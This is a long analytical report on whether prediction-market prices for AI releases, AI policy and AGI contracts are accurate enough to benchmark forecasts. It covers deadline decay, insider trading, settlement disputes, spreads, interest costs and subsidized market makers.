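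Nobody seems to have published a calibration test of only the AI contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket or Manifold, but one should be possible. Le classified Polymarket's contracts by searching their titles for patterns, and a similar search could pick out those on AI. The contracts would then need grouping by event, since a dozen contracts with different deadlines for the same model all depend on one release.

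Such a dataset may still omit the largest questions about AI. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, suggests that the exchanges may lack the right questions, such as whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI and whether selling US chips to China will help it win the AI race. Such questions take years to answer, depend on a decision that may never happen, or have no clear test for settling them.

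### AI policy

The published record of AI policy forecasts is too small to test calibration. Metaculus includes questions on AI laws and export bans in its AI total, but doesn't score them separately. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives one example, a question on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk in the United States on May 1, 2026, which resolved yes. The State of AI Report predicted that early implementation of the EU's AI Act would be softer than expected, and later graded that prediction "partial". It gave no probability, so the prediction can't have a Brier score.

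That makes two graded outcomes, and neither has published prices from 90, 30 and 7 days before. The exchanges have probably settled many more contracts on AI bills and court cases, and their trading records would contain the prices. But detecting a 10-point error at a price of 70% would require at least 81 independent decisions, and there probably haven't been that many major AI policy decisions since the exchanges grew large.

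An analyst collecting these contracts should separate scheduled decisions from open-ended ones. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had until September 30 to sign or veto SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, and he vetoed it on September 29. A contract on that decision would have had some of the features that make FOMC decisions easier to predict, with a known decision-maker, a deadline and two main outcomes. It would have lacked the long series of similar decisions that the FOMC produces at its eight scheduled meetings a year.

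Federal preemption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, is usually an open-ended question. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote settled the question for that bill, but Congress could put a similar moratorium in any later one. A contract on preemption "by the end of the year" therefore covers many possible votes, most of them unscheduled.

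A date written into law can also change. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. A contract on whether the rules would apply on time was partly a bet on whether EU lawmakers would approve the delay before August.

### Prices that should fall when nothing happens

Many AI contracts depend on whether an event happens by a certain date. The probability should usually fall as the deadline approaches, even without news, because less time is left for the event to happen.

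Suppose a law has a 30% chance of passing within 12 months, and the chance is spread evenly over the year. The probability that it doesn't pass in 12 months is 70%. For that to be true, the probability that it doesn't pass in any six-month period must be the square root of 0.7, or about 84%. After six months with no law, the probability that it will pass in the remaining six is therefore about 16%. In general, with m months left,

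p = 1 − 0.7^(m/12)

| Months left | Chance the law will pass by the deadline |
|---|---|
| 12 | 30% |
| 9 | 23% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 1 | 3% |

If the price is still 30 cents after six quiet months, traders must think the law has become more likely, because a 30% chance in six months is the same rate as a 51% chance in a year. The price has not changed, but the monthly rate it implies has doubled.

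Real prices can come close to this pattern. In late March 2026, PredictMarketCap reported that traders gave GPT-5.5 a 58% chance of release by April and 89% by June. If the deadlines were the last days of those months, the prices imply that on each day the model was still unreleased, its chance of release was about 2.3% through April and 2.2% in May and June. Traders apparently had little idea which weeks were the most likely for a release.

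Laws are less likely to pass at a constant rate. In April 2026, Struct showed a price of 27 cents for a Polymarket contract on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027. With a constant rate and no progress on a bill, the price should fall to about 4 cents by the beginning of December. But Congress often leaves large bills until the last weeks of the year. If the whole 27% chance came from a possible deal in late December, the price should stay at 27 cents until then. Both paths are consistent with good calibration, so an analyst can't call a price wrong just because it didn't fall.

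Counting results before the deadline can also be misleading. Of 100 independent contracts like the one in the table, about 16 will have paid out after six months because their laws passed. The rest cannot settle as "no" until the deadline, so a count of settled contracts would show events with a 30% chance happening every time.

The older review of Metaculus had this problem. Of 41 questions about the date of some AI development, only seven had been resolved, and six of those developments had happened earlier than forecast. Developments that were running late couldn't yet appear among the resolved questions, so this result is weak evidence that forecasters were too slow to expect progress. Counting the unresolved questions too, the reviewer found that forecasters had given five developments at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two had happened. To avoid this bias, an analyst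 should choose contracts by their original deadline and wait until that date has passed for all of them, including those that paid out early.

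## Insider trading and disputed settlement in AI contracts

The price of a contract on an AI release date may be accurate because some traders already know the date. In that case, its accuracy is weak evidence of how well traders can forecast. A contract can also settle in a way that doesn't match the event people thought they were betting on.

### Confirmed cases and suspicious trades

OpenAI has confirmed that it dismissed an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report by Wired. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell which contracts the employee traded or whether the bets moved prices.

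The evidence for other insider trading on OpenAI events comes from trading patterns. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (pseudonymous accounts on the blockchain that records Polymarket's trades) as suspicious, based on factors including account age, trading history and bet size. The flagged trades concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

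The timing of the bets is suspicious, but the number of winning wallets adds little evidence of insider trading. All 13 bets would win or lose together, so they amount to one correct prediction, and one person can open many wallets. Public rumors could also attract new traders just before a launch. A fair test would count the new wallets that made equally large bets and lost.

Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, a trader using another new wallet bet that he would return, and made over $16,000. News outlets were already reporting talks about his return, so the trader may not have needed inside information.

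The Information reported a similar pattern in December 2025. A handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. The company released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Their owners are unknown.

The most detailed allegations are against a Google software engineer. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused him of looking at confidential company data, then risking about $2.75 million on Polymarket and making about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Some of the bets were on who would be Google's most searched person of 2025. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) calls this the first such case against an employee of a public company. The engineer has asked the court to dismiss the charges,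 according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

A contract on a model release has the same weakness as one on search rankings. Employees can know the answer before the public does, and the company's own announcement settles the contract.

Government decisions create similar opportunities. In October 2026, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly predicted the next White House press secretary, according to ABC 10 News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). Someone drafting an executive order on AI would have an insider's advantage in trading a contract on AI policy.

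### Enforcement and new rules

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once presented informed trading as a benefit, telling Axios that the exchange "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*).

Both exchanges became stricter about insider trading in early 2026. Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, reports that Kalshi fined a user for trading on information he had obtained while working for the YouTuber MrBeast. In late March, Kalshi announced that it would block politicians, athletes and other relevant people from trading in certain political and sports contracts. Those blocks would not obviously cover an AI company's engineers.

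The same month, Polymarket published new rules forbidding trades based on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and bets by people who can influence the outcome. By August, the company had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026).

The CFTC's enforcement director said in March that insider trading law applies to prediction markets. In May, the agency filed a civil case against the Google engineer alongside the criminal one, as Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* describes.

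In November, the CFTC approved new reporting requirements for event contracts. According to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026), exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and the reporting system starts on January 29, 2027. Such data could show whether one person or 13 people were behind a group of new wallets. But the rule may not help with trades on Polymarket's main exchange, which is offshore.

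If enforcement against insider trading works, past accuracy will also become a worse guide to the accuracy of new prices. Records from 2024 and 2025 may include many prices that insiders corrected just before a release. Later prices could be less accurate at the same horizon because fewer insiders trade.

### What insiders do to prices

An insider who knows that a model will launch this week can profit by buying at any price below a dollar. Each purchase tends to make the price more accurate, so Coplan's argument is right but incomplete.

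Suppose 100 contracts each cover whether a company will release a model in a given week, and public information supports a 50% chance for each. Without insiders, every price is 50 cents and the Brier score is 0.25. Now suppose insiders trade in half the contracts and push those prices to 95 cents when a release is coming and 5 cents when it isn't. The squared error in that half falls to 0.0025. The overall score falls to about 0.126, roughly half what it was, although the other traders are no better at forecasting.

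The insider's profit comes from other traders, often market makers, who are firms or individuals that offer to buy and sell throughout the day and earn the spread, the gap between their two prices. Market makers can't tell which customers know the answer. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 how they would respond, and a simple version of their model can be worked out by counting.

Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying out and, of every 100 traders who arrive, 20 know the outcome and the other 80 buy or sell at random.

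- If the event is going to happen, 60 traders buy (the 20 insiders and 40 others) and 40 sell.
- If it isn't, 40 buy and 60 sell.

When someone buys, the chance that the event will happen is therefore 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, so a market maker has to charge 60 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, the market maker can pay only 40 cents when someone sells.

| Traders who know the outcome | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Spread |
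|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 cents |
| 5% | 47.5 cents | 52.5 cents | 5 cents |
| 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 10 cents |
| 20% | 40 cents | 60 cents | 20 cents |
| 50% | 25 cents | 75 cents | 50 cents |

Ordinary traders then have to pay 60 cents for a contract that is worth 50 on public information. Some will leave, which raises the share of insiders among those who remain and widens the spread further. In the worst case, nobody will quote a price.

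A wide spread makes the last traded price a poor benchmark. If buyers bid 40 cents and sellers ask 60, the last price could be either, depending only on whether the most recent customer sold or bought.

The risk of insider trading can discourage trading long before anyone has inside information. A market maker who buys a contract on a product launch in March may still hold it in June, when an employee learns that the launch has slipped and starts selling. Traders who expect such losses have a reason to trade less from the start. Insiders may therefore make the price more accurate on the day before a release but less accurate three months earlier, when a benchmark for long-range forecasts would be more useful.

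PTG (2026), which represents firms that trade with their own money, told the CFTC that market quality requires fair access to information about an event. Its members have a commercial interest in that argument, but exchanges need traders like them to keep spreads narrow. It is unclear how much insiders have widened spreads in AI contracts, since these markets are small and would probably be thin even without insiders.

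An insider may also be able to change the outcome. An executive who has bet against a release by June 30 could delay the launch until July 1. Polymarket's rules now forbid that bet, but enforcing the ban requires someone to link the account to the executive.

### How the Fed limits insider trading

Fed officials also have valuable private information, but much stricter rules limit what they can do with it. The FOMC's communications policy bars members and staff from discussing monetary policy in public from the second Saturday before a meeting until the Thursday after it. Under investment rules that the committee adopted in 2022, senior officials can't own individual stocks or trade derivatives. They must give 45 days' notice of most trades and keep their investments for at least a year.

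Confidential Fed information still leaks, as when Jeffrey Lacker resigned as president of the Richmond Fed in 2017 over his part in a 2012 disclosure to a financial analyst. At an AI company, the main protections are confidentiality policies and the threat of dismissal or prosecution. The Information reported that more companies were making sure their existing trading policies also covered prediction markets.

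Fed insiders also have less certain knowledge to trade on. A committee member may have a good idea of how colleagues will vote, but the decision isn't final until they do. The Google engineer allegedly had access to the actual results. An OpenAI employee might know that a model is ready and what launch date the company has chosen.

The Fed usually wants traders to expect its decisions, while an AI company may want to surprise its competitors. Fed funds futures are also so heavily traded that a few informed people would be a tiny share of the market and have little effect on the spread. In a small AI contract, four accounts could be a large share of the market.

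### How often traders dispute the outcome

When a Polymarket contract ends, someone proposes an outcome to a settlement system called the UMA Optimistic Oracle. The proposal becomes final unless someone challenges it in time. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 529,408 contracts with a record of this process and found that 1,634 of them (0.31%) were challenged.

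However, those disputed contracts accounted for 8.6% of the trading volume, so the average disputed contract had about 28 times the volume of the average contract in the sample. Some of that trading may have been about the dispute itself, but the risk of a dispute is probably well above 0.31% for a popular contract.

The type of source that determines the outcome made a large difference:

| How the contract settles | Contracts | Disputed |
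|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports result | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| Contract description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

The last figure is based on only 18 disputes. For contracts on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word, the rate was 1.64%.

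After adjusting for subject and date, Mahrous and Di Pietro estimated that the odds of a dispute were 4.93 times as high (interval 3.25 to 7.47) for contracts with no identifiable source as for those with a mechanical data feed. Some contracts in the first group may have had a source that the researchers' software couldn't read.

Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in a contract's rules was also associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, so rules four grades harder would have about 2.3 times the odds. This doesn't prove that simpler wording prevents disputes, because complicated events may need complicated rules.

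A dispute doesn't mean the final outcome was wrong, and a contract can settle in a way that surprises traders without anyone filing a challenge. About 0.4% of the 802,863 contracts in the wider sample did not end with a clear yes or no. Some paid 50 cents to each side, for example, so they have no outcome of 0 or 1 to use in a Brier score.

Two exchanges can also settle the same question differently. Cardi B appeared in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, and traders argued over whether she had performed. Polymarket ruled that she had, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds (Bloomberg, *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions*, 2026). *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reported that at least one Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC. A forecaster who gave "yes" a 90% chance would have scored well on Polymarket but had no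 usable score on Kalshi.

### A leaderboard contract with no leaderboard

AI contracts can have the same problem even when they look precise. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) gave an AI trading agent $200 to use on Kalshi for 26 days. They excluded one contract, "What will be the top AI model this month?", because its rules were too vague. It would pay out if a particular Claude model was "top-ranked" at 10 a.m. on April 30, 2026.

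Kalshi had specified the model and the time to the minute, but not the ranking. Gu and colleagues point out that plausible rankings, such as those from LMArena (now Arena) and Artificial Analysis, can disagree on the same day. Whoever at the exchange chose the ranking therefore determined the outcome. Kagan works at Kalshi's research arm, so this criticism came partly from inside the company. Later versions of the contract specify the Arena leaderboard.

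Kalshi's terms for an earlier contract on the top AI did link to that leaderboard, but they also let the exchange start a review of the outcome "at its sole discretion". Some discretion is probably unavoidable, since a website can fail or publish an obvious mistake. But it means traders have to predict the exchange's judgment as well as the ranking.

More detailed rules reduce this uncertainty but don't necessarily make the result more meaningful. According to DeFi Rate, if two companies are still tied after every other check in the December 2026 contract, Polymarket chooses the winner by alphabetical order. Anthropic would then beat Google for a reason unrelated to the quality of their models.

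### When the price includes the ruling

Suppose a contract pays out if a company "achieves artificial general intelligence" by the end of next year. Traders think there is an 80% chance that the company will build a system that most of them would call AGI. They also think that, if it does, there is a 75% chance that the exchange will rule that the system counts. If the contract can't pay out in any other way, a fair price is

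0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The price of 60 cents would be a good forecast of the contract's outcome, but it would understate the chance of the event by 20 percentage points. The same price could also come from very different beliefs:

| Chance of the event | Chance that it counts, if it happens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 60 cents |
| 80% | 75% | 60 cents |
| 95% | 63% | 60 cents |

A calibration test wouldn't detect this problem. Contracts priced at 60 cents could pay out 60% of the time even if the events they cover happen 80% of the time.

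The difference can also reverse a comparison between a forecaster and the market. Suppose a forecaster gives the event an 80% chance, which is exactly right. These are the expected Brier scores:

| Scored against | Forecaster at 80% | Market at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the event happens | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Whether the contract pays out | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Scored against the contract, the forecaster does worse than someone who always says 50%, despite being right about the event.

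The price can also move without any news about AI. If the exchange announced that it would accept any system of this kind, the second probability would rise to 100%, raising the price from 60 to 80 cents. Someone watching only the price might think AGI had become more likely.

Contracts on rate decisions have almost no uncertainty about settlement. They settle on published numbers, so traders rarely have reason to dispute the outcome.

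Exchanges can make an AGI contract easier to settle by asking whether a company will announce AGI, as Polymarket does in its contract on OpenAI. People can usually check whether the company has made an announcement, though they may still argue over ambiguous wording. But the price then depends on the company's publicity as well as its technology.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will have AGI by the deadline. If it does, it announces this half the time. If it doesn't, there is still a 5% chance that it makes the announcement. The fair price is

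0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095

Nearly half of the 9.5 cents comes from the chance of an announcement without AGI. If the company became more eager for publicity and that 5% rose to 15%, the price would almost double to 18.5 cents with no change in the technology.

An announcement contract is also more exposed to insider trading than a contract on whether a company "achieves AGI". A few people at the company know what it plans to announce, and some of them can change the date, but nobody there can be sure how an exchange will interpret "achieves AGI". A contract that settles on an independent test would better avoid both insider trading and disputed settlement if the rules specify the test and the people running it don't trade, though it would measure only performance on that test.

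## How much liquidity and how short a horizon would be needed

Even a contract with clear rules and no insiders can have a price too imprecise to judge forecasts by. How precise the price must be depends on the comparison. A price that may be off by 5 points is good enough to show that a forecast of 90% was unusual, but not whether 62% was better than 58%. No study seems to have established a minimum amount of trading or a maximum horizon for a benchmark. Some limits can be calculated, but they depend on the fees traders pay and what they could earn on their money elsewhere.

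### The spread

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and buyers bid 54 cents for it while sellers ask 62. Someone who thinks the event has a 61% chance won't pay 62 cents, and someone who thinks it has a 55% chance won't sell at 54. The quotes fit any probability from 54% to 62%, so they give no reason to prefer a forecast of 56% to one of 60%.

Fees widen the band. According to Bürgi and colleagues, through April 2025 Kalshi charged traders who accepted an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. At these prices the fee is about 1.7 cents, so a trader would have to believe the probability was above 63.6% to buy or below 52.3% to sell, a band about 11 points wide. Near 50 cents, even a one-cent spread would leave a band of about 4.5 points.

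The midpoint, 58 cents, isn't necessarily what most traders believe. In a thesis on prediction markets, Hassoun notes that visible orders in thin markets reflect only some traders' beliefs, because moderate beliefs often go unobserved.

A wide spread is less of a problem for judging hundreds of forecasts than for judging one, because errors in the midpoint average out as long as it isn't consistently too high or too low. If the true probability is equally likely to be anywhere in an 8-point band, using the midpoint adds only about 0.0005 to the expected Brier score.

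Spreads are fairly narrow on contracts that trade often. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) estimated spreads from how prices bounce between purchases and sales. For contracts with at least 30 trades in a month, the median was 1.1 cents in 2025 and 1.4 cents in early 2026, when Polymarket began charging fees. Another of their estimates comes to about 2.5 cents for science and technology, a category that includes AI and weather.

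Contracts that few people trade seem to have much wider spreads. Free Systems' *Building the truth machine* finds that political contracts on both exchanges typically have a spread of more than 20% of the midpoint, which would be more than 11 cents at a midpoint of 58 cents. The spread on an obscure AI bill contract is probably closer to this than to Qin and Yang's medians.

Wide spreads matter most for unlikely events. Quantcha's *What Kalshi’s Margin Filing Means for Options Premium Sellers* looked at heavy favorites in Kalshi's finance and economics contracts on September 29, 2026. The favored side typically cost about 96 cents, with median spreads of 5 to 8 cents. That implies a bid of about 4 cents and an ask of 9 to 12 cents for the unlikely side, so the event's probability could be 4% or nearly three times that.

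The best quotes may also cover very little money. Bürgi and colleagues show the offers on a Kalshi inflation contract six days before the data came out. The spread was 4 cents, from 28 to 32, but only $33.60 of "yes" contracts were on sale at 32 cents, and only $16.80 of "no" contracts at 72. A trader could have removed both quotes with about $50 and changed the apparent probability.

### The cost of waiting

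A trader who bets on a four-year contract may have to leave money with the exchange for four years. Suppose an event certainly won't happen, but a four-year contract on it trades at 10 cents. Betting against it costs 90 cents and pays a dollar at the end, a return of 2.7% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, traders who only want to make money have no reason to correct the price.

The price stops being worth correcting when both choices pay the same. With price q, annual interest rate r and T years to settlement:

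(1 − q) × (1 + r)^T = 1

q = 1 − (1 + r)^(−T)

At 4% interest, a contract that is sure to pay nothing can trade as high as about 14.5 cents with four years left, or about 0.3 cents with 30 days left, before traders have a reason to correct the price. These are upper limits rather than predictions, because the price stays that high only if someone is willing to buy.

Waiting discourages buyers as well as sellers. Let p be the true probability and d = (1 + r)^(−T). The price can then be anywhere between

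p × d and 1 − (1 − p) × d

without offering anyone a bet that beats the savings account. The width of this range is 1 − d, whatever the probability. Over four years, a contract with a true probability of 50% could trade anywhere from 42.7 to 57.3 cents, and one with a true probability of 2% anywhere from 1.7 to 16.2 cents. A long horizon therefore blurs the price much as a wide spread does.

It also reduces trading. A buyer and a seller can both expect to earn more than 4% a year only if their probabilities differ by at least (1 + r)^T − 1, which is 0.3 points over 30 days and 17 points over four years. Two well-informed people who disagree by 10 points about AI in 2030 would have no reason to bet against each other unless they enjoyed betting.

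The range of prices that traders have no financial reason to correct narrows as settlement approaches. With four years left, a contract certain to pay nothing can trade as high as 14.5 cents before correcting the price becomes profitable. That limit falls to 11.1 cents with three years left, 7.5 with two and 3.8 with one. The probability implied by a contract on AGI by 2030 could therefore fall by about 4 points in a year, as if there had been news, even if nobody had changed their mind.

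### Interest on positions

Exchanges can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open bets. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on both cash and positions, for US users with an average balance of at least $250. The rate started at 4.05%, according to Kalshi's announcement, and can change at any time. Interactive Brokers pays 3.13% on the market value of positions in its event contracts, called Forecast Contracts.

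Polymarket pays 4% on 13 listed events, which cover elections, national leaders and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. None is about AI, so a four-year AI contract would carry the full cost of waiting.

The share of the cost that interest removes depends on what traders could earn elsewhere. The table shows the highest price a worthless contract can stay at.

| Time to settlement | No interest, 4% elsewhere | 3.5% interest, 4% elsewhere | 3.5% interest, 8% elsewhere |
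|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3 cents | Under 0.1 cents | 0.3 cents |
| 90 days | 1.0 cents | 0.1 cents | 1.0 cents |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents | 0.5 cents | 4.2 cents |
| 2 years | 7.5 cents | 1.0 cents | 8.2 cents |
| 4 years | 14.5 cents | 1.9 cents | 15.7 cents |

Earning 3.5% interest on a bet almost eliminates the reluctance to wait for someone whose alternative is a savings account at 4%. A trading firm that expects 8% on its money is, even with that interest, about as reluctant as that saver would be without it. The rate can also change, so nobody can be sure how much interest a four-year position will earn.

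Quantcha's figures are a rough test of whether waiting affects actual prices. Favorites cost about 96 cents whether they settled in two months or two years, although those that settle later should be cheaper if waiting lowers prices. Spreads were no wider at the longer horizon. This fits the small effect in the table for savers on an exchange that pays interest. But Quantcha included only favorites priced at 90 cents or more, so any that the wait had pushed below that level would be missing.

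Exchanges can also require traders to put up less money. When a trader bets against several outcomes and at most one can happen, at most one of the bets can lose. Kalshi's *Collateral return* gives an example of two such bets that cost $1.30 together. At least one must pay a dollar, so Kalshi holds only 30 cents. This would help with a contract on which company will have the best AI model, but not with a single yes-or-no contract on an AI law. It wouldn't help with a series of contracts with different deadlines either, since a law that passes by June has also passed by December.

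In September 2026, Kalshi asked the CFTC to allow margin, which would let some traders put up only part of a position's cost. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the plan excludes sports, culture and "mentions" (bets on what someone will say). According to Quantcha, traders could get margin only through certain financial firms or by qualifying to clear their own trades, and the required share would rise to 100% as settlement approached. The filing gives no rate, but Quantcha uses one-fifth as an illustration. At that rate, and with no interest on the rest, the price of a worthless four-year contract could stay as high as about 3.3 cents, instead of 14.5.

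### What a subsidized market would cost

If too few people want to trade AI contracts, a sponsor could pay for an automatic market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. The economist Robin Hanson designed one based on the logarithmic scoring rule. It keeps a running total

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts it has sold, and b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. Each trader pays the increase in C. The price of "yes" is e^(y/b) divided by the sum in brackets, so when traders buy only "yes" contracts, the cost of raising the price from p₀ to p₁ simplifies to

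b × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))

With b = $10,000, moving the price from 50% to 60% costs 10,000 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about $2,231.

That figure overstates how well the market resists manipulation. The buyer gets about 4,055 contracts, which are worth $2,027 on average if the true probability is 50%, so the expected loss is about $204. A company that wanted journalists to report a 60% chance for its next model could easily afford that.

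Another trader who knows that 50% is right can expect to make the same $204 by pushing the price back. The expected profit grows roughly with the square of the error, so it is about $50 for a 5-point error and $2 for a 1-point error. If finding out that a price is 5 points too high takes $200 worth of work, b would have to be about $40,000 to make the work worthwhile.

Lost interest reduces this incentive further. Pushing the price back from 60% to 50% takes about $1,823, which would earn $310 in a savings account over four years at 4%, more than the $204 from the correction. A trader who cared only about money would stop at about 57%, the top of the range in which lost interest outweighs the gain from correcting the price further. Over 30 days, the lost interest would be only about $6.

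The sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $6,931, on each contract that starts at 50%, and loses that much if traders push the price all the way to the correct outcome before trading ends. If trading instead stops at 80%, and that probability is right, the average loss is about $1,927. Starting an unlikely event at 10% instead of 50% raises the largest possible loss to about $23,000, but if 10% is right, the average loss is at most about $3,250.

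A sponsor who wanted to test calibration would need many contracts. Reliably detecting a 10-point error at a price of 70% takes about 165 independent outcomes, which gives these budgets for contracts that start at 50%:

| b | Cost to move 50% to 60% | Expected profit from correcting a 10-point error | Largest loss per contract | Largest loss on 165 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $223 | $20 | $693 | $114,000 |
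| $10,000 | $2,231 | $204 | $6,931 | $1.14 million |
| $100,000 | $22,314 | $2,041 | $69,315 | $11.4 million |

The middle budget is small for the industry, at about $8 for every million dollars that Kalshi handled in the third quarter of 2026. Free Systems suggests that exchanges could use revenue from sports betting to pay for trading in political and policy contracts, with help from philanthropists or governments.

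Exchanges already have other ways to subsidize trading. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes daily payments to traders who post offers close to the midpoint. Unlike an automatic market maker, this subsidy depends on traders choosing to quote prices, and they could stop when a contract becomes risky.

Both kinds of subsidy work badly when insiders know the answer. On a contract about a model's release date, a sponsor might pay most of the $6,931 to the developer's employees. The money would be better spent on contracts about independent tests or votes in Congress.

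### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

Markets with as few as 20 to 60 participants have produced accurate forecasts, according to research by the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz that Free Systems cites. These examples don't show how often markets that small are wrong.

*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025), the best-known comparison of larger markets, covers political contracts on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US election campaign. On the eve of the election, prices favored the correct outcome for 93% of contracts on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract.

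Those percentages don't prove that small markets are better, because the exchanges listed different contracts and some may have been harder to predict. They are also hit rates, and many of the contracts depended on the same election. Free Systems reports a more useful result, that contracts with more trading weren't more accurate after Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of event.

Other researchers have compared contracts in different ways:

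| Source | Sample | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Huang | Over 2,500 political contracts | Amount of trading | No gain in accuracy from more trading |
| Bürgi and colleagues | 46,282 Kalshi contracts | Total volume | Biased prices in all five volume groups, most in the smallest |
| Asterisk | 5,703 settled contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket | Total volume | Greater accuracy with volume only for contracts lasting 90 days or more |
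| Bellwether | About 3,000 settled contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket | Spread and depth | No relation to accuracy |
| Qin and Yang | 1,019 settled Polymarket contracts | Estimated spread | Lower Brier scores with wider spreads |

Bürgi and colleagues found small differences between lightly and heavily traded contracts. They estimate that a 10-cent contract pays out about 8.0% of the time in the group with the least trading and 8.7% in the group with the most, although average volume is roughly 190 times higher in the latter. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final spread above 20 cents, so their results don't cover the thinnest markets.

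Bellwether's *How We Built a Trustworthy Price* describes a price tracker whose developers expected to use liquidity as a sign of quality but dropped the idea after finding no link between accuracy and either spread or depth. They cite a similar result by Paul Tetlock from the older exchange TradeSports, and suggest that extra liquidity attracts uninformed traders as well as informed ones.

Qin and Yang explain their surprising result in a similar way, arguing that wide spreads keep casual bettors out of specialized markets and leave the pricing to experts. That may be right, but the contracts with wide spreads could also have been easier to predict. Contracts priced near 0 or 100 cents usually have much lower Brier scores than those near 50, and Qin and Yang's linear control for average price can't capture that difference.

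Asterisk's result is the most encouraging evidence that liquidity helps, and it concerns the long horizons that many AI questions need. The cost of tying up money might explain it, since a long contract may attract informed traders only if the possible profit is large. But popular long-running questions may also be easier to forecast.

In all of these studies, traders chose which contracts to trade. A contract may attract little money because its price is already right, or a lot because the outcome is uncertain and exciting. The results are good evidence that volume is a poor guide to which prices to trust, but they don't show what would happen if a sponsor added money to a particular AI contract. A better test would be to subsidize a randomly chosen half of a set of AI contracts and compare the forecast errors of the two halves.

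Any minimum volume would also depend on how people count volume. Qin and Yang found $60.9 billion of trading in Polymarket's records, but only $28.6 billion after removing entries that came from routing orders through the platform.

Manipulation is a separate reason to want depth. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in a 2009 paper that a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average. In their model, the other traders know that someone may be pushing the price, so they have more to gain from finding out the true probability. The model shows that this is possible under its assumptions, but not how often it happens. In a thin AI contract, the extra profit may be too small to pay for anyone's research.

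Free Systems estimated how much money it would take to move the price of each political contract by 5 cents. It judged prices suitable for news reports for only the 1.3% of contracts that were expensive enough to move. The other prices may still be accurate, but a reader can't tell whether they reflect what traders know or one person's recent order.

Bellwether reduces this risk by averaging prices over at least six hours and weighting each trade by size. If 40,000 contracts trade at 58 cents on Polymarket and 5,000 trade at 35 cents on Kalshi, the average is about 55 cents. But if the two markets have identical rules, at least one price must be wrong by 11.5 points or more, and the average doesn't show this. The average also reacts slowly to real news.

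Comparing prices across exchanges is a useful check because a large gap reveals an error before the contract settles. Clinton and Huang found such gaps between identical contracts, and opportunities to profit from them peaked in the last two weeks of the campaign. But many events can't be checked this way. Free Systems found that only 18% of 1,826 active election events appeared on both Kalshi and Polymarket, and suspects that the overlap is even smaller for legislation.

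### Conditions for an AI benchmark

The monthly contracts on which AI model is best come closest to meeting these requirements. They settle within weeks and trade heavily, but they produce only 12 outcomes a year, so collecting 165 would take almost 14 years even if successive months were independent. Contracts on AI laws could produce outcomes faster if exchanges listed many separate bills, but most of those contracts would probably need a subsidy.

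The conditions in the table are those a benchmark needs to separate forecasts 5 points apart on a single contract, unless the table gives another figure.

| Condition | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Under 5 cents, including fees | Derived |
| Depth | Correcting a 5-point error pays for the research needed to find it, which means b of about $40,000 if the research costs $200 | Derived from a guessed research cost |
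| Volume | No known minimum, since most comparisons found little or no gain in accuracy from more trading | Measured |
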